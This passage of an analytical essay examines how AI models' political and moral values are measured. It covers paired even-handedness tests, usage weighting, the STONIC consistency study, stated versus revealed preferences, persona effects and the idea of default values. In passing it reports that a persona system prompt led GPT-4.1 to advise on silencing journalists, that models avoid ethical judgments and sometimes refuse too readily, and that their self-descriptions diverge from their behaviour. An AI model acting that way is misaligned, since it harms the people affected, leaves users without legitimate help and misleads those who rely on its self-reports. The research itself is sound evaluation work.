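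The choice of grader matters less, but it still affects the results. Sonnet 4.5 graded the main test, and in a check it agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of the pairs. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the two graders disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair even-handed when one reply sounded helpful but didn't do what the user asked.

Newer Claude models score close to the maximum on even-handedness. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an article on a machine-run news site, reports that Anthropic announced a score of 99% for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 in October 2026. The site could not find how many prompt pairs or which grader produced that result, so it ran its own test with 36 pairs. Two of the Claude models were even-handed on 34 to 36 of them. Thirty-six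 pairs are too few to confirm Anthropic's figure, because a model that is even-handed 92% of the time has about a one in 20 chance of passing them all.

Even a perfect score on the paired test wouldn't show that a model has no default lean, because the test measures whether the model responds equally well to requests from both sides. A model could write equally good essays for and against gun control and still favour one side when a user asks for an essay on gun control without specifying a position. Röttger and colleagues found something close to this: their models usually wrote what they were told to, but favoured one side on many issues when the prompt didn't specify one.

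### Whose use is typical?

Designing any of these tests requires choosing whose requests to copy. The IssueBench logs come from people who compared models on a public website, shared their conversations through a browser plug-in, or used a free service that recorded them. These people may differ from the average ChatGPT user. OpenAI and Anthropic focused their tests on American politics. Requests also depend on the product, since people tag Grok in arguments on X but mostly ask a writing assistant for drafts.

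The tester must also decide how much each request counts. Röttger and colleagues give all 212 issues the same weight, although the groups of prompts they started from ranged from 15 to 540 messages. They also count each template once, however many people sent it. All of their test prompts are writing requests, which made up only about 27% of the political messages they found. Anthropic also weights its pairs equally, but suggests that an ideal test might give more weight to topics that matter more to the public.

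To reflect actual use, a tester would weight the model's lean on each kind of request, ℓ, by that kind's share of the traffic, w:

average lean = w₁ℓ₁ + w₂ℓ₂ + … + wₙℓₙ

These shares can determine which side a model appears to be on. Suppose two products run on GPT 5.4 mini, one that answers questions about immigration and one that drafts texts about it, and the users of both have the same mix of slants as the 150 immigration prompts Chalkidis found in the logs. The leans in this table are those Chalkidis measured with model-written prompts. A negative lean is in favour of immigration, and a positive lean is in favour of restricting it.

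| User's slant | Share of requests | Lean when answering questions | Lean when drafting texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| For immigration | 8% | −0.78 | −1.82 |
| Neutral | 57% | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| For restriction | 35% | −0.04 | +0.85 |
| Weighted average | | −0.09 | +0.15 |

The same model leans slightly in favour of immigration in one product and slightly against it in the other. If the tester gave the three slants equal weight, as a designed test usually does, the averages would be −0.28 and −0.32, and the model would seem to favour immigration in both products. Each of these averages is correct for a different population of requests.

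Someone worried about a model's influence on public opinion might reasonably weight each text by the size of its audience instead of counting every request equally. A speech that a politician drafts with a model may reach millions of people, while most answers have one reader. However, neither the logs nor the developers' tests record audience size.

### Requests that already take a side

One objection to using typical requests is that many of them tell the model which values to show. About 70% of the prompts Chalkidis found in the logs were neutral, and the rest were unevenly slanted. Of the 64 slanted prompts about immigration, 52 favoured restriction, and 83 of the 106 slanted prompts about AI were sceptical of it. In the example, the drafting tool's lean of +0.15 comes entirely from its users, because the model's texts showed no lean on average when the request was neutral.

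The objection is sound against treating a usage-weighted average as the model's default values. It is weaker if the aim is to learn what a product adds to public debate, because the slanted texts reach readers regardless of who chose the slant.

Testers who want to measure the defaults can keep only the neutral requests, but they then have to decide which ones are neutral. Chalkidis's results on climate change show how much that decision matters. Testers who use the typical baseline therefore still have to find a balanced prompt, although they now have real examples to judge.

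Discarding the slanted requests also loses information about the model. When answering questions, GPT 5.4 mini shifted its answers considerably towards users who favoured immigration and hardly at all towards those who wanted to restrict it. The number of users on each side can't explain this, because each figure is an average within one group. One set of prompts may have been worded more strongly than the other, since Chalkidis asked Claude to match them but did not check that it had. If the prompts do match, the asymmetry comes from the model, and a test with only neutral prompts would miss it. Testers can keep this information by publishing a separate result for each slant and kind of request. Readers can then weight the results to suit the product or country that concerns them.

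## Whether ratings, choices and free answers agree

If several ways of questioning a model produced the same values, it would matter less which of them a tester treated as neutral. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) tests how often they disagree and describes a case in which the answers of one open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, differed widely. The model rated five suggested replies to someone's personal problem, one at a time, and gave the highest rating to a reply about personal growth and building a support network. When it chose between pairs of the same replies, a different reply won all eight of its comparisons. When it wrote its own answer, it recommended seeing a divorce attorney and making a plan.

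### Convergent validity and the ten Schwartz values

Two measures of the same trait have convergent validity when they use different methods and give similar results. A questionnaire about generosity would have it if people with high scores also gave more to charity.

Agreement with another measure is weak evidence if nobody has checked that measure. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026), a review of studies in which language models label or score text, found that researchers most often validate the results by comparing them with another measure of the same thing. In seven papers the other measure came from an off-the-shelf program, and in five of those the researchers hadn't checked that it worked for their task.

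Comparing methods also requires a common list of values. Many researchers use the ten in psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which also describes which values tend to conflict, such as self-direction and conformity. The standard questionnaire, the PVQ-40, contains 40 short portraits of people, and respondents rate how similar they are to each one. Testers average the ratings for each value, then subtract the respondent's average over all 40 items to cancel any bias towards high or low ratings. The ten resulting scores show the relative priority of each value. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses this scoring method.

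### The same situations in three formats

Chetvergov and colleagues took 5,144 situations from four existing collections: 3,000 dilemmas for AI systems, 1,360 everyday dilemmas, 680 short moral choices and the 104 user questions in Value Portrait. Each situation comes with two written responses, or five in Value Portrait. They tested 35 configurations, each an open model with a fixed prompt layout and settings. Of these, 20 were instruction-tuned models and 15 were base models. Every configuration went through the situations in three formats, at a temperature of zero:

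- Rating: the model saw one response at a time and chose one of six phrases, from "not like me at all" to "very much like me".
- Choice: the model chose between two responses, and saw each pair in both orders.
- Free answer: the model saw no responses and wrote briefly what should be done and why.

To test whether ratings predict choices, the researchers counted how often a model chose the response it had rated higher. They counted a pair with tied ratings as half and gave the four collections equal weight. A model whose ratings and choices were unrelated would score about 50%.

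This score could be calculated for 17 configurations, and ten of them passed every check. Passing required a statistically significant effect, valid answers to at least 80% of the requests in each collection, and a result that didn't depend on any one collection. The median score among the ten was 73%, and the highest was 86%, for Qwen3.6 27B. Because of the rule for ties, even a perfectly consistent model would score below 100% if it often gave two responses the same rating.

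Ten of the 17 configurations passed, but the evidence that ratings predict choices is stronger than that count suggests. The other seven also favoured their higher-rated responses in all four collections, and their overall effects were significant. They seem to have failed only because too many of their answers were missing or invalid.

The researchers then used a scoring model to build Schwartz profiles from the ratings, choices and free answers, and compared the order of the ten values across the profiles. A rank correlation of 1 means two profiles have the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated.

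| Profiles compared | Configurations | Median rank correlation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating and choice | 17 | 0.73 | −0.38 to 0.95 |
| Rating and free answer | 18 | 0.43 | −0.48 to 0.66 |
| Choice and free answer | 23 | 0.50 | 0.13 to 0.70 |
| PVQ-40 and free answer | 14 | 0.04 | −0.18 to 0.46 |

The PVQ-40 has the weakest link to the free answers, but it differs from them in content as well as format, because its portraits are unrelated to the 5,144 situations.

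The next table shows each value's average rank. The columns cover different sets of configurations because more models could write a free answer than give a valid rating.

| Value | PVQ-40 | Rating | Choice | Free answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction (thinking and choosing for oneself) | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Universalism (concern for everyone and for nature) | 2 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Benevolence (care for people close to one) | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
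| Hedonism (pleasure) | 4 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Security (safety and stability) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Stimulation (novelty and excitement) | 6 | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Achievement (personal success) | 7 | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| Tradition (respect for customs) | 8 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Conformity (restraint and following rules) | 9 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Power (status and control) | 10 | 8 | 10 | 10 |

Conformity ranked first in these models' ratings but low on the PVQ-40, so testers who used only one of the two would reach opposite conclusions about it. Power ranked low in all four columns.

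Self-direction and conformity were the top two values in 19 of the 23 configurations with a choice profile, even though Schwartz's theory treats them as opposed. Because models from so many developers share this odd combination, the written responses or the scoring probably caused it, at least in part.

In a further test, each model chose between its own free answer and the written responses. All 17 configurations with enough valid data preferred their own answer. The median score was 0.79, on a scale from −1 (the model never chose its own answer) to 1 (it always did, in both orders). This could reflect consistent values, but a model might also prefer its free answer because it includes reasons and is therefore fuller, or because its style is familiar. Pairing the written responses with another model's free answer would help separate these explanations.

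### Why most base models dropped out

Only one of the 15 base models, Granite 3.3 8B, gave enough valid ratings for a comparison, and it gave a valid rating for only a third of the requests. The prompt asked for exactly one of the six phrases, and the software treated any other reply as missing, which excluded most of the base models' replies.

The question format strongly affected how often base models gave valid answers. Four Qwen base models gave valid answers to nearly all the choice questions but almost none of the rating questions. Any text counted as a valid free answer, so 14 of the 15 base models received a profile, although some of that text may not have answered the question.

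Some instruction-tuned models failed in the same way, and Phi-3 Medium gave no valid ratings or choices. The results therefore describe only models that follow strict formatting instructions, and don't show whether the others have consistent values.

### How the scoring changes the profile

The drop in agreement from 0.73 for choices to 0.43 for free answers comes partly from the scoring. In the main method, one model extracts statements that express a value, and another, ValueLlama, judges whether each statement supports or opposes each of the ten values. This gives every text a list of ten numbers, v. For a situation with two responses, A and B, that the model rates r_A and r_B, the method amounts to

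rating profile = (r_A − r_B)/2 × (v_A − v_B)

choice profile = v_A − v_B if the model chooses A, or v_B − v_A if it chooses B

If a model rates response A above response B and then chooses A, its rating and choice profiles point in the same direction even if the scoring models misread both responses. A free answer is a new text with its own scoring errors, which lower its profile's agreement with the other two.

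Chetvergov and colleagues scored the same free answers in four other ways. DeBERTa detects which values a text mentions, and FULCRA estimates a whole value profile at once.

| Scoring method | Highest values | Lowest values | Answers with any value found |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueLlama, extracted statements | Benevolence, security, conformity | Universalism, power | 53% |
| DeBERTa, extracted statements | Universalism, security, conformity | Power, achievement | 96% |
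| DeBERTa, sentence by sentence | Security, conformity, benevolence | Achievement, tradition | 97% |
| DeBERTa, whole answer | Security, conformity, benevolence | Tradition, achievement | 97% |
| FULCRA | Benevolence, security, self-direction | Stimulation, tradition | 97% |

ValueLlama ranked universalism near the bottom and DeBERTa ranked it at the top, although both worked from the same extracted statements. The two methods gave the same leading value for only 29.5% of individual answers. Some of this disagreement is legitimate, because an answer can mention a value without supporting it, as when it warns against seeking power.

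Three people also marked which values appeared in 200 of the answers, and agreed with each other only moderately. The researchers calculated how often each method gave a higher score to a value that the people had found than to one they hadn't. Random guessing would give 50%. ValueLlama scored 58.5% and DeBERTa with extracted statements scored 78.4%. FULCRA scored 89.3%, but only on the 91 answers for which it had scores.

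The main method was therefore the worst at finding the values that people saw, though its makers designed it to judge support and opposition, not to detect every value. FULCRA found several values in nearly every answer and scored the top two almost equally, so it is a poor guide to which value ranks first.

### Stated preferences, revealed preferences and "it depends"

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which an observer infers from their choices. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) apply this distinction to language models. They infer a model's stated preference from its answer to a general question and its revealed preference from its choices in specific cases. They describe the general question as a "neutral, context-free setting", and so treat an empty context as neutral.

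Their paired questions aren't always equivalent. In one pair, the first question is whether people put physical attractiveness before financial success when they choose a partner. The follow-up tells the model that it is a man named Peter and has it choose between two women. A model could answer that most people put looks first and still choose the woman with the higher income without contradiction.

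Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested whether the gap between stated and revealed preferences depends on the answers a model is allowed to give. They ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, for each of 24 models. For the stated ranking, they asked the model which of two values should generally take priority. For the revealed ranking, they had it choose between two actions in each of 3,000 dilemmas about AI systems. Another model had already labeled each action with the values it supports, so each choice counted as a win for the values behind the chosen action and a loss for those behind the other.

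| Answers allowed when stating values | Answers allowed in dilemmas | Rank correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|
| One of the two values | One of the two actions | Varied widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Also "equal" or "depends" | One of the two actions | Much higher; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Also "equal" or "depends" | Also "equal" or "depends" | Near zero or negative for many models |

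The rise from 0.2 to 0.7 probably occurs because a forced answer hides indifference. A model with no general view on whether privacy matters more than creativity still has to pick one, and its choice may depend on the wording or the order. Many such answers make the stated ranking partly arbitrary. When the models could say "equal" or "depends", they did so in at least 48% of comparisons. The researchers dropped these neutral answers, so the new ranking used only the comparisons where a model took a position.

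Allowing neutral answers in the dilemmas had the opposite effect because it left some models' revealed rankings dependent on a handful of choices. These models, including 8-billion-parameter versions of Mistral 3, gave a neutral answer to nearly every dilemma. A negative correlation doesn't show that a model acts against its stated values. The correlation between two unrelated rankings of 16 values has a standard deviation of 1/√15, or about 0.26, so modest negative correlations would often occur by chance.

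Dropping neutral answers can also distort a ranking that has plenty of data. Each value appears in 150 of the stated comparisons, because it is compared with 15 other values in two orders and five wordings. Suppose a model picks one value once and answers "depends" the other 149 times. That value has a win rate of 100% and ranks above one that the model picks 120 times and rejects 30 times.

Mahajan and colleagues leave out neutral answers because keeping them would produce many ties. But those ties may be the correct result for a model with no general order of priorities. A tester could skip ranking the values and measure how often the model's decisions agree when it takes a position both times.

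"Depends" can also mean different things in the two tests. In reply to an abstract question about privacy and security, it may be a reasonable request for more facts. A dilemma already supplies many of those facts, so the same reply may be a way to avoid judging. Models seem to avoid moral judgments when they can. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) let 20 models choose which of two questions to answer, and all 20 tended to avoid requests for ethical judgments.

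Reminding a model of its stated values doesn't reliably make its choices match them. Mahajan and colleagues put each model's stated ranking in the system prompt and told it to follow that order in the dilemmas. Agreement rarely improved, and for the Claude models it fell. Models may be unable to apply a strict order of 16 values, or the method of inferring values from actions may be too crude to show when they do. Rakshit and colleagues similarly found that explicit reasoning didn't remove the gap between the values models endorsed and the dialogue they wrote.

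### From professed values to action

A choice in an imagined dilemma may be closer to a stated preference than a revealed one. Wang and colleagues argue that such a choice reveals little because the model faces no consequences. In their own experiments, a model had to start whichever task it picked. A stricter test is whether a preference a model expresses in one place affects its work in another.

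Zhou and Ackerman ran such a test in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They fitted utilities to seven models' choices between outcomes, and these utilities correctly predicted 94% of held-out choices. Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. The researchers told the model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome, which the model had earlier ranked either high or low. Three judge models compared entries written for high-ranked outcomes with entries written for low-ranked ones, without knowing which were which.

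The researchers ran the same comparison with other changes to the prompt. The percentages leave out ties.

| Entry tested | Compared with | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort | No appeal | 76.8% |
| Model described as "world-class" | Model described as "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

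The preferred outcomes made no detectable difference. The appeal for effort shows that the models could do better work and the judges could recognise it. The result for harmful outcomes shows that the models didn't ignore what the sponsor would fund.

The design is unusually clear, but it tests only one way a preference might affect behaviour. Three of the four sets of outcomes involved saving lives, grouped by country, religion or animal species. A model could prefer to save one group over another and still write equally good essays for both, as most users would want.

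Preferences seem to have more influence when the task involves choosing or advising. Zhou and Ackerman report that Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) found, in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, that models' preferences matched their advice on donations and their pattern of refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. When Betley and colleagues asked models to pick at random between two leisure activities for a user, GPT, Gemini and some Claude models more often picked the activities they had said they preferred. In an exploratory experiment, models also worked harder to complete a money transfer when they favoured the recipient.

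Models' descriptions of their own habits also predict their behavior poorly. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questionnaire items about habits that people notice in chatbots, such as refusing too readily or adding disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times, and the answers grouped into five stable traits. The models also replied to 20 ordinary requests, and 151 people rated a sample of the replies for the same traits.

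The correlation between a model's description of itself and the human ratings averaged only 0.09, and for caution it was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as slightly more guarded. Wordiness was a partial exception, at 0.40. The questionnaire was still internally consistent, with a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.93 for every trait. These traits are habits rather than moral values, but habits are easier to observe, which makes them a useful test of how far to trust a model's self-description.

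Contreras also found a case in which two methods agreed, possibly for the wrong reason. Self-descriptions of responsiveness, or how well a model adapts to the user, correlated at 0.53 with ratings by judge models but only 0.18 with ratings by people. A tester who relied on judge models would have found good convergent validity.

### No stable values, or different things measured?

Random error in either measure lowers the correlation between them. If each measure has a reliability between 0 (all noise) and 1 (no noise), the expected correlation is

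measured correlation = true correlation × √(reliability 1 × reliability 2)

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that the rating profiles in STONIC have a reliability of 0.9 and the free-answer profiles, whose scoring is less certain, have a reliability of 0.5. A measured correlation of 0.43 would then correspond to a true correlation of 0.43/√0.45, or about 0.64. Noise could therefore explain much of the disagreement in STONIC, but not the gap that Contreras found in caution, where correcting for reliability only changes the correlation from −0.14 to −0.18.

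People's questionnaire answers also match their choices poorly. Huang and colleagues had ten models and 47 people complete the PVQ-40, a values questionnaire, and choose between actions in situations from Reddit. The correlation between the value profiles from the two tasks was 0.32 for models and 0.41 for people. Few would conclude from the human result that people have no values, so the model result is weak evidence that models have none.

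However, the choices in that study may provide little evidence about any particular model. All ten models' choice profiles were almost identical, with correlations of at least 0.99, and also matched the average profile for people. The most natural explanation is that some of the listed actions were better advice than others, regardless of the chooser's values.

The methods also measure different things. A rating shows whether a response is acceptable to the model, a choice shows which of two responses it prefers, and a free answer shows what it brings up without being given a list. A person with stable values might rate honesty and kindness equally, choose kindness when the two conflict, and write mostly about safety. Averaging the three results would hide these differences.

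A model's choices can follow a clear pattern that the model describes badly. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between drugs, policies or software with four listed attributes, such as safety and effectiveness. A simple formula fitted to earlier choices predicted 80% of new ones. But the attribute a model named as most important matched the formula's in only 61% of cases.

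If the methods measure different but stable things, each should give the same profile when a tester repeats it with new situations. In STONIC, the link between ratings and choices held in all four collections, but the leading value in free answers changed. It was security in the AI dilemmas and the short moral choices, benevolence in Value Portrait, and conformity in the everyday dilemmas, narrowly ahead of benevolence. The collections raise different issues, so some change is reasonable even for a model with stable values.

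Splitting one collection of situations at random into two halves would be a fairer test. If free answers to both halves gave the same profile, and that profile still differed from the one based on ratings, then free answers and ratings would be measuring different things. If the two halves gave different profiles, free answers would not have revealed a stable profile, and the tester would need more situations or better scoring before comparing them with anything else.

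## Whether a model has default values if no context is neutral

A sceptic could take the evidence on context a step further and deny that models have default values at all. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A model gives every answer in some context.
2. Changing the context changes the answer.
3. No context has a better claim than the others to show what the model values.
4. Therefore a model has no default values, only values in a context.

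The first premise is true, since every prompt has some wording and layout, but it proves very little on its own. Doctors take every blood pressure reading in some setting, and many patients have higher readings in a clinic than at home, but this doesn't mean that these patients have no blood pressure. The argument therefore depends on the second and third premises, and on the step from them to the conclusion.

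### How much changes when a model plays someone else

The second premise leaves open how much the answers change. A severe test is to give the model a persona and see whether anything stays the same.

In *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and Cho (2024) gave seven models 200 random personas, built from details such as age, occupation, religion and country. The models answered one questionnaire on Schwartz's values and another on five moral foundations (harm, fairness, loyalty to one's group, authority and purity). On average, about 60% of the responses fell on a single option out of six, regardless of persona. The models ranked the values similarly with and without personas, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.98. Lee and colleagues call this persistence "inertia" and attribute it to strong preferences in the models.

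One of their checks shows less than they suggest. They drew three sets of 200 personas, found that the average answers correlated at about 0.99, and concluded that the bias lies in the models and not in the personas. But large random samples from the same population have similar averages even if the individuals differ enormously, which is why opinion polls work. The correlation shows that 200 personas are enough for a stable average, not how much each persona affects the answers.

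The stability also varied by foundation. On harm and fairness, about 90% of answers fell on two neighbouring options, compared with 62% to 68% for the other three foundations. On a six-point scale, the average score for tradition ranged from 2.48 for non-religious personas to 4.32 for Orthodox ones. One of the harm items says that hurting a defenceless animal is among the worst things a person could do. Most people of any age, job or religion would agree, so a model that played all 200 personas perfectly would also hardly vary its answer. To distinguish inertia from accurate role-play, a tester would have to compare the spread of the model's answers with the spread among real people who fit the descriptions.

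When Lee and colleagues shuffled the order of the moral items, which should have been a trivial change, it had a larger effect than the personas did. Relative to the average rating, the score for harm fell from +0.60 to +0.14, and the score for authority rose from −0.54 to −0.08. The rank correlation between the rankings of the five foundations before and after shuffling is only 0.60 (calculated from the published scores).

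*Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2025) found that one model's answers depended heavily on whether it had a persona. With only the questionnaire's plain instructions, the prompt with the least context, GPT-4 ranked obeying rules first among 19 values and caring for people close to one 18th. People typically rank them 16th and first. The researchers then told the model to answer as a person with a particular value, such as protecting nature, and averaged the results over many such values. Caring for people close to one rose to third place at one temperature and first at another. For the other five models, however, the order of the values was broadly similar under all the prompts.

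Rozen and colleagues also checked whether the models' values fit together as people's do. People who prize novelty usually prize independence too, and care less about conformity. For GPT-4 at temperature zero, the mismatch with this human pattern was 0.92 under the plain prompt and 0.23 when the prompt named a value, where 0 is a perfect match. They conclude that, without a suitable context, the answers probably reflect quirks of the training data rather than a coherent set of values.

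That conclusion is too strong, because the human pattern describes how people differ from one another. Giving a model the same plain prompt 300 times is like questioning one person 300 times, and even a person with firm values would show little of that pattern. Naming different values in the prompts makes the model play many different characters. Their answers match the human pattern better, which shows that the model has learned which values tend to go together in people. It could have learned this without holding any of those values itself.

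Playing a character doesn't always change what a model will do. In *Personascope* (2026), Berczi, Kim and colleagues measured separately how fully a model adopts an identity and how far its behaviour shifts on questions that involve values. GPT-4.1 introduced itself as Voldemort whether it picked up the role from examples in the prompt or from a system prompt. When a user asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, it refused if the role came from examples but gave advice if the role came from a system prompt. Many combinations of model and character produced a new identity with little change in behaviour, but none produced a large change in behaviour without a new identity.

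These results mostly concern harmful requests, which safety training targets directly, so a model's opinions on tax might change more easily. The results also depend on how the tests are worded. One score fell from 0.80 to zero when Berczi and colleagues replaced a leading question with an open one.

### When the prompt supplies the opinion

The strongest evidence for the second premise comes from Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*. They gave seven leading models a 70-item political questionnaire under 13 system prompts. One was a baseline, and the other 12 described economic left-wingers, economic right-wingers, libertarians and authoritarians, each at three levels of intensity. The descriptions used phrases such as "You believe" and were up to 250 words long. Each model completed the questionnaire ten times under each prompt,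 which gave 63,700 answers in total.

The researchers then divided the variance, a measure of how widely the scores spread, among its sources. An interaction here means that a prompt moves some models further than others. The last column shows what remains after subtracting the published shares.

| Scale | Prompt | Model | Interaction of prompt and model | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic (left to market) | 88.2% | 2.5% | 8.4% | 1.0% |
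| Society (progress to tradition) | 93.1% | 0.7% | 5.1% | 1.1% |

This is compatible with Lee and colleagues' findings because the two kinds of persona give the model different tasks. A model told that it is a 50-year-old Catholic farm manager has to guess that person's views, while a model told that all wealth is theft has been given the view. Twelve of the 13 prompts tell the model which values to show, so they can't reveal its default values, only how well it follows instructions. A model that follows these prompts well may still have stable default values.

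Bućan and colleagues also tested DeepSeek with a 228-word persona that had no political content and was about as long as the most extreme personas. It moved the model's position 3.9 points from the baseline, compared with an average of 37.8 points for the four extreme personas. The test covered only one model and one neutral persona, but it suggests that a long system prompt has little effect on a political score unless it includes political content.

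A weaker form of the second premise still holds. Shuffling a questionnaire, or asking for a Reddit post instead of a school essay, can change a model's answers even though neither change specifies which values to show. These are the changes that cast doubt on the idea of a default.

### Why variance shares depend on the contexts chosen

The 88% figure applies only to these seven models under these 13 prompts, and different prompts would have changed it.

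Suppose two models score 45 and 55 on a scale from 0 to 100 when they have no special instructions. A tester tries three contexts. One lowers both scores by s points, one leaves them alone and one raises them by s. The models are always ten points apart, so each is five points from their shared average, and the variance due to the model is 5² = 25. The variance due to context is

(s² + 0 + s²)/3 = 2s²/3

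The model's share of the total is therefore

25 / (25 + 2s²/3)

| Contexts chosen | First model's scores | Second model's scores | Share due to context | Share due to model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild (s = 3) | 42, 45, 48 | 52, 55, 58 | 19% | 81% |
| Moderate (s = 10) | 35, 45, 55 | 45, 55, 65 | 73% | 27% |
| Extreme (s = 40) | 5, 45, 85 | 15, 55, 95 | 98% | 2% |

The models are the same in every row. A tester who used only mild contexts would report that the choice of model accounts for most of the variance, while one who used extreme contexts would report that it hardly matters.

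Published studies disagree about how much context affects the values a model expresses. Sakhawat and colleagues (2026) kept the persona fixed and varied the wording of the questions, and found that the choice of model explained over 90% of the variance. Bućan and colleagues varied the persona and kept the wording fixed, and they point out that this difference in design is why the results conflict. They found that context explained a large share of the variance, but concede that this is "partly by construction", since they designed the prompts to cover the whole political range.

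They maintain, however, that the small share for the model is a real finding, because models that refused to comply would have produced a larger one. The experiment did show that all seven models comply. But once they comply, more extreme prompts automatically shrink the model's share, as in the last row of the example, so the small share can't show that the models have similar defaults. With the baseline prompt, Qwen chose the neutral option for 81.6% of its answers and Gemini for 6.4%, a difference users would surely notice.

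Bućan and colleagues kept the wording of the questions fixed, so their table also doesn't show how much that wording matters. On the 8 Values test, a quiz with the same four political scales, Kamal and colleagues found that the wording of the instructions significantly affected every score they analysed in every model.

To estimate how much context matters in practice, a tester would need to sample contexts from a real population, such as the requests a product receives. Few of those requests will tell the model to be a hardline authoritarian, so the share due to context would probably be well below 88%.

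### The case for a standard context

The third premise is that no context is privileged. Colour poses a similar problem, which people have solved by convention. A white shirt looks orange under a sodium street lamp, but people don't conclude that its colour is unreal. We still call it white, because the colour of a thing is roughly how it looks to a person with normal vision in daylight. Paint and textile companies use a more precise standard and inspect samples under lamps with an agreed spectrum.

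A tester could likewise define a model's default values as the answers it gives under a designated prompt. Developers' documents offer some support for this definition, because they describe how a model should behave without special instructions. OpenAI's promise that ChatGPT will be "objective by default" applies to that condition. Anthropic trains Claude on a constitution that explicitly describes a character and a set of values (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026, *Where is the Mind?*). A tester checking whether a company has kept such a promise should test the model under the condition the promise refers to.

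Even the condition "without instructions" is ambiguous, so testers have to specify which version of the model they mean. It could be the model that other companies pay to use, with no system prompt, or the model in the developer's own app, which has a long one. The app version is closer to what the public uses, but the developer can change its system prompt at any time.

A designated prompt allows fair comparisons between models, but not predictions about other contexts. Standard light is more useful for prediction because a surface reflects a fixed proportion of each wavelength, and anyone who measures those proportions can calculate how the surface will look under another lamp. Nobody has a similar way to predict a model's essay on a subject from its answer to a survey question about it. Two models could also match on a standard questionnaire and differ in the tasks people give them, just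 as two fabrics can match in daylight and clash under shop lighting.

Daylight is also a sensible standard because people see most things in it. Users rarely send a model a survey statement with four lettered options, so the main reason to treat that format as the standard is that earlier researchers usually used it. A common kind of request would be a better standard.

Choosing a reference point doesn't make it politically neutral either. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that political neutrality is not well defined, so if bias means a departure from neutrality, it isn't well defined either. A tester can say that a model's answers under the standard prompt are closer to Democrats' answers than to Republicans', but to call them biased, the tester also needs an argument about what the answers should be.

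The reference point can also distort findings about how models change. In the study by Bućan and colleagues, six of the seven models started on the left, so they had further to go to reach the right-wing economic target. The most extreme right-wing persona moved the models 52 points from their baselines on average, and the most extreme left-wing one moved them 38 points. Those distances suggest that the models move right more readily. However, they ended up 11.5 points from the right-wing target and 7.9 points from the left-wing one, which suggests that they move left more readily. The gap between the two distances would have looked quite different if measured from the middle of the scale.

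### Why changing answers don't rule out values

Even if the sceptic is right about the third premise and no context is privileged, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a thing can have a stable property that appears differently in different conditions. Salt dissolves in water but not in cooking oil, yet it has a fixed chemistry, and we don't have to treat either liquid as the true test of it.

A model's values could be a pattern of this kind. With the same weights, a model might present both sides when a user asks how a wealth tax works, argue for the tax when a student wants an essay, and argue against it when someone wants a column for a business newsletter. If it does so reliably, the pattern is a lasting fact about the model, although no single answer shows it.

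This reply can attribute values to programs that have none. Any program with fixed weights has some pattern of responses, even one whose answers on tax depend on whether the prompt has an even number of letters, and we wouldn't say that program values anything. To count as a value, a pattern has to be simpler than a list of all the contexts and their answers, and it has to predict answers in contexts the tester hasn't tried.

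Some philosophers apply a similar test to beliefs and desires. According to Beckmann and Butlin, Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman hold that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing a coherent and fairly simple set of them predicts its behaviour well enough. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look at a model's internal representations as well as its dispositions to act. A tester interested only in values can use the predictive part without deciding whether models have minds, by estimating a model's priorities in some contexts and checking whether they predict its behaviour in others.

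By this test, a model can have some values and lack others. A tester could safely predict that a model will rank nuclear war near the bottom in a new writing task, but would often be wrong about how it will rank deaths averted in different world regions. The sceptic may therefore be right about preferences between regions but wrong about the preference against nuclear war.

Bućan and colleagues also found differences between models that a single score would not show. When personas combined an economic position with a view on the power of government, four of the models spread out over 31% to 39% of the possible range, while Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini covered only 13% to 15% and stayed fairly close to where they began. Under the most extreme authoritarian persona, however, all seven models tended to change their answers most on the same questions, with an average correlation of 0.79. We can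 learn from this shared pattern how language models in general understand authoritarianism, but little about any particular model.

### The same argument applied to people

If answers that change with the context showed that a model has no values, they would show the same about people. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), the psychologist Paul Slovic reviewed decades of experiments in which people's preferences changed with how they were asked. In one well-known type of experiment, people choose between a bet with a good chance of a small prize and a bet with a small chance of a large prize. Many choose the safer bet but, when asked to price each one, demand more money for the riskier bet. They seem to focus more on the odds when choosing and more on the prize when pricing. Slovic concluded that people often construct a preference while answering instead of recalling one they already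 have.

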